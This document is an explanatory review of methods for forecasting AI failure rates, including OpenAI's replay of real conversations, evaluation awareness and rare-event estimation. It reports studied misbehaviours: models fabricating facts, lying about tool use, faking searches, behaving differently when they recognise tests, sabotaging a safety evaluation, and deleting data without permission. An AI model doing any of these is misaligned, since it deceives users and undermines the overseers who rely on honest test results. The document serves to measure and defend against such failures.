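Reporting a separate rate for severe failures avoids having to choose how much more a severe failure counts than a minor one, and good performance elsewhere can't offset a high rate. Wu and colleagues report such a rate beside their weighted score. The systems' responses had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases.

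The drawback is that the severe failure rate is estimated less precisely than the overall rate. Suppose a system has 100 failures in 1,000 independent cases, 5 of them severe. The overall failure rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. The severe failure rate is 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.16% to 1.2%, so the upper bound is about seven times the lower. A tester needs about 430 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rival system halves the overall rate, and about 9,400 to have the same chance of detecting that it halves the severe rate.

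The 1,100 items in *First, do NOHARM* include reworded versions of the same cases, and results for versions of one case had correlations of 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for clustered questions, the test is therefore only as informative as one with about 116 to 183 independent items. With that many items, a severe-harm rate of 2.9% has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four clinical AI tools, which had the lowest rates.

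A weighted total avoids this imprecision only by giving severe failures little weight. In the example with 95 minor failures and 5 severe ones, the standard error is about 10% of the total when all failures count equally. It rises to 25% when a severe failure counts 24 times as much as a minor one, and to 38% when it counts 100 times as much. For the severe failures alone, it is 45%. Reporting both the weighted total and the severe count, each with its interval, lets readers see this trade-off.

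The rate of severe errors also depends on how "severe" is defined. Wu and colleagues counted an action as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most extreme rating, and otherwise moved it down a level. This prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the rate, but if each physician independently recognised 80% of truly severe errors, all three would recognise only 51% of them.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading their severe-harm rate as the frequency of harmful events in real care. To estimate that frequency, a hospital would need to know its own mix of cases and how often its doctors follow bad advice. It would need another method to estimate the frequency of severe failures too rare to appear in the test.

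## OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates from replayed conversations

OpenAI uses records of conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as it does in real use, so nobody has to estimate an operational profile.

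Three of the researchers had described an earlier version in a December 2025 blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in March, that work could predict whether a type of misbehaviour was about to become much more common. The card included a pilot set of forecasts.

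### Five steps

1. Sample: draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Replay: have the new model write the next reply.
3. Audit: search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast: fix the grading instructions, grade all the replies, and use the share of failures in each category as the forecast.
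5. Check: after release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way.

If 25 of 100,000 replayed replies are hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply.

When test items are sampled by message, a conversation with a hundred user messages is a hundred times as likely to supply a given item as a conversation with one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead describes sampling uniformly among conversations, which would give long and short ones equal weight. If models misbehave more often late in long conversations, the two methods will produce different failure rates from the same traffic.

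The sample leaves out a lot of traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which lets other software call the model) or the coding agent Codex. The excluded conversations probably differ from the included ones, since someone who wants help with a crime has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat. With measured rates as low as 0.06%, even a small excluded share could contain most of the failures.

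The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts, lying about tools or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For the deception categories, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

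The forecasts cover the model's own output. OpenAI has other safeguards that can block a bad reply, so it expects fewer to reach users.

### The Challenging Prompts baseline

OpenAI's system cards also report results on Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They help find weaknesses, but models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21% of the Challenging Prompts in that category and in 0.063% of ordinary turns.

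To compare the two methods, Williams and colleagues converted these scores to rates with a separate fitted line for each category:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

They fitted each line to data from three earlier models. For harassment, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the prompts, and their failure rates in use were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on the prompts but a higher rate in use than GPT-5, so the line fits poorly. It gives a forecast of 47.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, whose actual rate was 63.4.

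GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which caused a different problem because zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore smoothed every count, replacing K failures in N tests with a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). When K is zero, the smoothed rate depends only on the number of prompts, so a smaller set would have given a higher forecast. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

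Scores for the same model can also change a great deal between reports. In a March system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives 1.0% for the same model and category. In both cards, OpenAI warns only that values "may vary slightly".

### Correct directions for large changes

In support of the forecasts, OpenAI most emphasises how often they correctly predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

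The 13 cases come from three releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a short version posted on a forum, attributes the result to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the cases belong to that release. The researchers worked out the other nine retrospectively. The replays got all four GPT-5.4 cases right, and Challenging Prompts got two of them right.

Three of the baseline's six misses came from the extremism prompts. No model failed any of them, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the replayed conversations predicted 9 of 10 directions correctly and the baseline predicted 7. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted 9 directions correctly and the replayed conversations predicted 8.

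Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change a lot. This matters even more for a second baseline, which assumes that the new model's rates will equal the previous model's. That baseline's error is the size of the change, so selecting the categories that changed most also selects those where the baseline did worst. The replay forecasts were more accurate than this baseline in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9.

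### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues publicly preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, hypotheses and tests. The first hypothesis was that the replays would forecast failure rates more accurately than the previous model's rates across all 20 categories. The second was that they would forecast more accurately than Challenging Prompts in the nine categories where both existed.

They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right:

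loss = −[θ × ln(p) + (1 − θ) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and θ is the observed rate, and the loss is lowest when the two are equal. The test averages the difference in loss between the two methods over the categories. If neither method is better, each category's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible sign patterns that favour the replays at least as much as the observed pattern does.

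| Version of the forecasts | Better than previous rates | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, as first registered | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, revised before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

No version supported the first hypothesis. In the final version, the replays had a slightly worse average loss than the previous rates.

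The second result needs more care because the researchers found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and fixing it made the baseline stronger. They say the final result is no longer confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05, because people who know the outcomes can unintentionally let them influence which errors they look for. This correction weakened the case for their own method, so bias in its favour seems unlikely. But a p-value of 0.047 from nine categories graded by the same model is modest evidence.

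OpenAI's blog post on the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is less careful than the paper. It calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but doesn't mention that the researchers revised them after the release or that the first hypothesis failed.

### The scoring rule favours common failures

The test counts every category once, but common failures affect the loss far more than rare ones. The table shows seven of the 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 turns, and the last column is the replay's loss minus the loss from using GPT-5.2's rate, in hundred-thousandths. A positive number means GPT-5.2's rate was the better forecast.

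| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
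| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

The differences for all 20 categories add up to +64.6, and the first three rows largely determine this total. For a rare failure, the penalty for a wrong forecast is roughly θ × ln(θ/p) − θ + p. In the table's units, the penalty for underestimating the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 was about 105, compared with about 2.5 for underestimating the rate of extremism by a factor of 3.5.

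Because of this, one typing error could change the result. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting the error accounts for almost all of the change in the first test between April and the final version.

Outside the formal tests, the researchers mostly use a simpler measure, the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 20, or the reverse, the error is 2. An error of a given size counts the same for rare and common failures. Neither measure accounts for severity, so an invented fact counts as much as advice on violence.

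OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 for the forecasts as a whole. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, over 60 forecasts for three releases. However, the categories differ so much in frequency that almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

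### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that the behaviour would fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate. The actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

An error like this has two possible sources. People may have different conversations with the new model than with the old one, or the replay may treat the model differently from the real service, for example by giving it tools that respond in another way. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release:

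forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations by comparing the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations. The second measures how faithful the test environment is by comparing the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside it. The errors from these two sources can partly cancel.

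Changed conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, the self-replay would have found at most 1.7 × 2.5, or about 4 cases per 100,000, while real use had 35. The test environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was replay software that differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

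This is encouraging, because a company can repair its test software but can't control what its users will ask. But the result comes from one release of a model that was broadly similar to the last. If a new model attracts new users or can do new kinds of work, the old conversations could be a much poorer guide. The replayed conversations were also quite old, ending on 31 January, while the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. While a single model was in use, the median category's rate varied more from week to week than it changed between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

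A developer can also measure the environment's bias before a release, by replaying the old model on its own conversations. The simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6, when the actual rate was 56.0. Assuming the same bias for GPT-5.4 would raise its forecast from 36.5 to

56.0 × 36.5/37.6 ≈ 54

which is much closer to the 63.4 that followed. For the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, this adjustment improves four forecasts, worsens three and leaves two about the same. The median error falls from about 1.5 to 1.25. Nine categories are too few to prove that the adjustment works, but OpenAI has since moved in this direction. The GPT-5.6 card compares one simulation with another instead of comparing a simulation with real use.

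### Where the 0.003% comes from

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of turns. To test it, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types to find. For an overall risk of 5% of missing one, each type can have a risk of 0.5%:

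Pr(fewer than 10 occurrences) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5% when the expected number is 20. The detectable rate is therefore

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

or about one turn in 35,000. A service that handles 100 million turns a day could have a new type of misbehaviour just below this rate and produce over 2,800 cases of it daily.

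Allowing for 100 types instead of ten would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. The assumption about the audit matters more. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences and still needed ten, the threshold would double. OpenAI's work on a related monitor for coding agents suggests that new types are harder to recognise. In an experiment described in the GPT-5.5 card, researchers removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least the second-highest rating seen in practice, but it gave fewer than half of them the top rating, and people mainly review cases rated that high.

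The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour. The only new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in this series of models is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this one success is little evidence that the audit would catch a rare behaviour.

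The 0.003% threshold is based on 700,000 conversations that took place after release, so it also doesn't show what a replay can detect before release. By the same rule, a replay of 200,000 conversations, about the number sampled from GPT-5.2's deployment, has a threshold of 0.01%. OpenAI's blog post gives a much lower limit, one in 200,000 messages, or 0.0005%. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Estimating the rate of rarer failures requires other methods, which deliberately search for failures and then correct for the bias this introduces.

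### Models that recognise a test

Reweighting relies on a model responding to an input in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can break this assumption. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it believes a conversation is real and 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test items but only 5% of real conversations, it will fail on about 0.12% of test items and in about 1.9% of real conversations. Reweighting the test items can't correct this, because the model would respond differently to the same items in use.

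Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

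| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The copy often recognised tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

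The pooled figures for scheming depend heavily on how the tests are weighted. About 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 samples come from one of the 15 tests, in which GPT-5.2 could sabotage a safety evaluation. In 44% of those samples the model stated that it was being tested, while it never did so in eight of the other tests. If each test counts equally, the average rate of such statements falls from 26.8% to about 4.5%, and the rate of metagaming falls from 62% to about 18%. Both are still more than a hundred times as high as in real use.

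Replayed conversations had slightly lower rates than real ones. One reply in the comments on the forum version suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that real use has more of them.

Similar rates of recognition are good evidence that replays avoid the most obvious problem. They don't show that the model behaves the same way in both settings, and in the calculator-hacking forecast it didn't, though probably for reasons other than recognition. The measurements also come from only one model. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, mentioned evaluation awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Because the replays use real messages, such a model may still treat them as real, but OpenAI would have to measure recognition rates again for each model.

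### Coding agents and later system cards

Replaying conversations is harder for agents, because a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each call can change files or reach other computers. Letting an untested model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

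OpenAI tested the imitation on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The GPT-5.6 card reports a lower rate, 42%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the tested model and the judge. A stronger judge may notice differences that a weaker one misses, so the earlier result may partly reflect the judge's limits.

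OpenAI has kept using the method. It forecast that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. Monitoring of employees' actual use then found an increase of similar size.

The record for ChatGPT is less complete. Between April and July, OpenAI changed its simulation so much that it said it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. In its April card, OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5. In its July card, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI measured harassment, because the July forecast for disallowed content overall was about the same as for GPT-5.5. Forecasts can test the method only if the developer keeps the measurement fixed until it can compare them with the outcomes.

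The July card reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception. It also identifies which forecast changes are statistically significant, using a threshold of 0.1 with no correction for the number of categories. That threshold could flag about two of 20 categories even if nothing had changed. The card flags four, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. The simulation found no calculator hacking, but given the earlier forecast, that is reassuring only if the repairs to the test environment worked.

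### Replaying public conversations

Without access to ChatGPT's private conversations, outsiders can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their transcripts published. WildChat is a poor match for current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

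Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but the forecasts are too imprecise for most decisions about a single model. For example, if the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 and it is off by a factor of 2.44, the actual rate could be about 8 or 49.

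A companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), gives less favourable figures. It covers five models instead of three, and 19 categories instead of 20. Outside testers usually can't see a model's chain of thought, so both publications also report how much worse the forecasts for the deception categories became when the grader couldn't see it either.

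| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with the chain of thought | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error without it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll say the numbers may differ because of the extra models. In both cases, hiding the chain of thought causes a fairly small loss on average, but in the companion post the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The results were much worse for six categories tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their table of categories. Six of the eight deception categories are agentic, and an error can't be less than 1, so the average over all eight should be at least 28 instead of 3.6. The 37 probably comes from unsmoothed rates, where a count close to zero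 can produce a huge ratio. Forecasts of agentic failures from WildChat are clearly poor, but the size of their error is uncertain.

They also note that with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This is the 3/n rule for runs without failures, and the match with the 0.003% for GPT-5.4 is a coincidence. One occurrence shows that a behaviour exists but does not provide nearly enough data to estimate its rate.

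### What outsiders can check

The registered forecasts are public, so anyone can compare them with the published results. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the failure counts from real use, because that requires access to the private conversations. The counts also depend on GPT-5 Thinking, which is the grader. If it missed the same kinds of failures in replayed and real conversations, both rates would be too low, but the forecast would still look accurate.

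Outsiders can run the WildChat test on any model they can access. Sheahan and Carroll ran it on 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts and having GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour models from its own company. They regraded the replies with a second judge and got nearly the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

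Such a test can rank models, but converting its results into real-world failure rates requires real-use data for at least some of those models. OpenAI has published a comparison of test results with real-use data only for its own models, so a WildChat result for another company's model has no known margin of error. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the July card, thezvi wishes that OpenAI and Anthropic would run their detailed tests on each other's models. The equivalent for deployment simulation would be for other companies to replay WildChat with their own models and publish how far the results were from their private failure rates, as Williams and colleagues have asked.

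## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure with a probability of one in a million per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent uses:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

A failure that occurs once in a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 inputs. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three million tests without a failure to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.

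A test can miss a rare failure because it leaves out the prompt that causes it, or because it runs that prompt too few times, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B generated one reply to each request, always using the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

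Errors by the grader, another language model, could account for part of that rise. If every reply were harmless but the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000, 63% of the requests would still get at least one flag.

### New prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows a particular behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a prompt that passes may still elicit a harmful reply 0.1% of the time, which is a warning that other prompts may do so more often.

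The method has four steps, all with natural logarithms:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

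Let Q be the score that only one prompt in n reaches. With a and b as the slope and intercept of the line,

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the solution as −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign on b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 prompts,

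Q ≈ (11.5 − 22.4)/8.0 ≈ −1.36

which converts back to an elicitation probability of about 2%. The forecast is 0.6% for 10,000 prompts and 5% for a million. The printed formula would give about 99% for 100,000 prompts, and over 97% for the prompt that the test measured at 0.1%. The slip is probably only in the text, because forecasts made that way would have been wildly wrong.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

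They tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their method fits a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors as factors, so 50 means a forecast 50 times too high or too low.

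| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the riskiest prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of these forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |

The line is clearly better than the baseline, but its forecasts are still off by a large factor, 50 on average. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average to produce an overall error of 50. When the forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, but 100,000 prompts per question allowed only one such split for each question and model.

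The last row of the table matters because risk can build up even when no single prompt is likely to elicit a harmful reply. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.01% chance of eliciting one, at least one harmful reply is almost certain.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts anticipated 75% of the cases where no test prompt elicited the keyword more than half the time but a later prompt did. This figure does not measure false alarms.

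### Whether the line holds

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, where both sets came from the same pool, so the errors in the table don't reflect any change in what people ask. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The 2% forecast would no longer apply once a new trick that works half the time spread.

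Even if deployment brings the same kinds of prompts as the test, the tail may not have the assumed shape. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual format that always defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance. The ten highest scores in the test would usually not reveal the problem. The forecast can also overestimate the risk. If some safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 1%, the line would still rise past that limit.

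When Jones and colleagues plotted the results from whole replies, many of the tails looked straight but some didn't. Their longest forecasts covered a factor of about 1,000 between test and deployment. They suggest that forecasting for billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, twice as far on a logarithmic scale. I would not extend the line that far without another check.

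Angell and colleagues also made forecasts for new prompts, using the distribution they observed in the test. If F is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, for example, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts were accurate on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, with 30% of the rewordings used as the test set and the rest as the new prompts. But the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the task easier than predicting new requests. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold that no test prompt exceeded, unless the tester adds an assumption about the tail.

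### Further replies to the same prompt

For a single prompt, a tester can make failures common by altering the model, then correct for the alteration. This is the importance-weighted estimator from the first section, applied to replies instead of inputs:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (p(y)/q(y)) × h(y)

Here N is the number of replies sampled from the altered model, p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and altered models write reply y, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model fails on one reply in 10,000, the altered model fails on half, and each failing reply is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model. Each failure then has a weight, p(y)/q(y), of 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model would contain about 500 failures and give an estimate of 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the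 original model would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

These weights are known because a model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer calculates each token's probability anyway. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. The weights in the bank chatbot example, where 95% of requests were routine, are assumptions about what people will do. Even if they come from good logs, they can be wrong or go out of date. In a long conversation, the tester also needs the user's next message, so the weights are no longer fully known. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, which again requires an assumption about what people will do.

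Angell and colleagues alter a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which steers it away from refusing. They keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original after a set number of tokens in each reply. They choose the settings in a pilot on 10% of the prompts. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

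On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 reweighted replies mostly agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled replies. The researchers also used 20 harmless but leading prompts for each of two faults, flattery and invented facts. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling requires.

The comparison is weak for the rarest failures. If a prompt's true failure rate is one in 100,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies contains no failure about 90% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out prompts whose sample contained no failure. In the other 10% of cases, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. Some of their reweighted estimates are far below one in 100,000, including one of five in a trillion, and no direct sample of this size could confirm them.

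### Precise estimates that are wrong

Known weights don't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose again that the original model fails on one reply in 10,000, but its failures take two equally common forms. The altered model produces the first form in half of its replies and the second in only one reply in 100,000, which is less often than the original model does.

| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
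| Probability in the original model | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Probability in the altered model | 50% | 0.001% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.0001 | 5 |

In 99% of samples of 1,000 replies, the second form never appears. The tester then sees about 500 failures with identical weights and gets an estimate of 0.005%, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 3% of the estimate. In the other 1%, the second form appears, usually once, and that single reply raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true rate.

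Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance / (true rate)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part depends on r, the altered model's failure rate, and the second depends on D, which measures how unevenly the altered model amplifies different failures. In the example, the first part is 1 and the second is about 25,000, while the total for direct sampling is about 10,000. The altered model's estimate therefore has two and a half times the variance of direct sampling, even though the altered model produces hundreds of failures where direct sampling would usually find none.

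The tester can't see this in the sample. With 500 identical weights, D appears to be zero and the effective sample size of the failures looks as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed effective sample size can stay high no matter how poorly the altered model covers the failures missing from the sample.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found both errors in tests for insecure code. For one task, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 0.012%, based on 21 failures. Two reweighted estimates were about 77 and 63 times too low, and even the upper ends of their 95% intervals were 50 and 38 times too low. None of the failing programs from the direct sample appeared among the altered model's failures. For another task, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

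### Newer methods for rare replies

Three methods from September and October 2026 are meant to improve on this. Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from an altered model instead of reweighting its replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and copies the partial replies that look most likely to end in failure. Yang and colleagues train the altered model to amplify failures more evenly.

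| Method | Bias | What makes the variance large | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, by Angell and colleagues | None if the altered model can write every failing reply | Uneven amplification | Examples of the behaviour and a graded pilot |
| Extrapolation, by Reichherzer and colleagues | Yes, if the trend isn't straight | Error in the slope | A second version of the model and many ungraded replies |
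| Weighted ensemble, by Liu and colleagues | None | Poor sorting of partial replies | Repeated sorting during generation |
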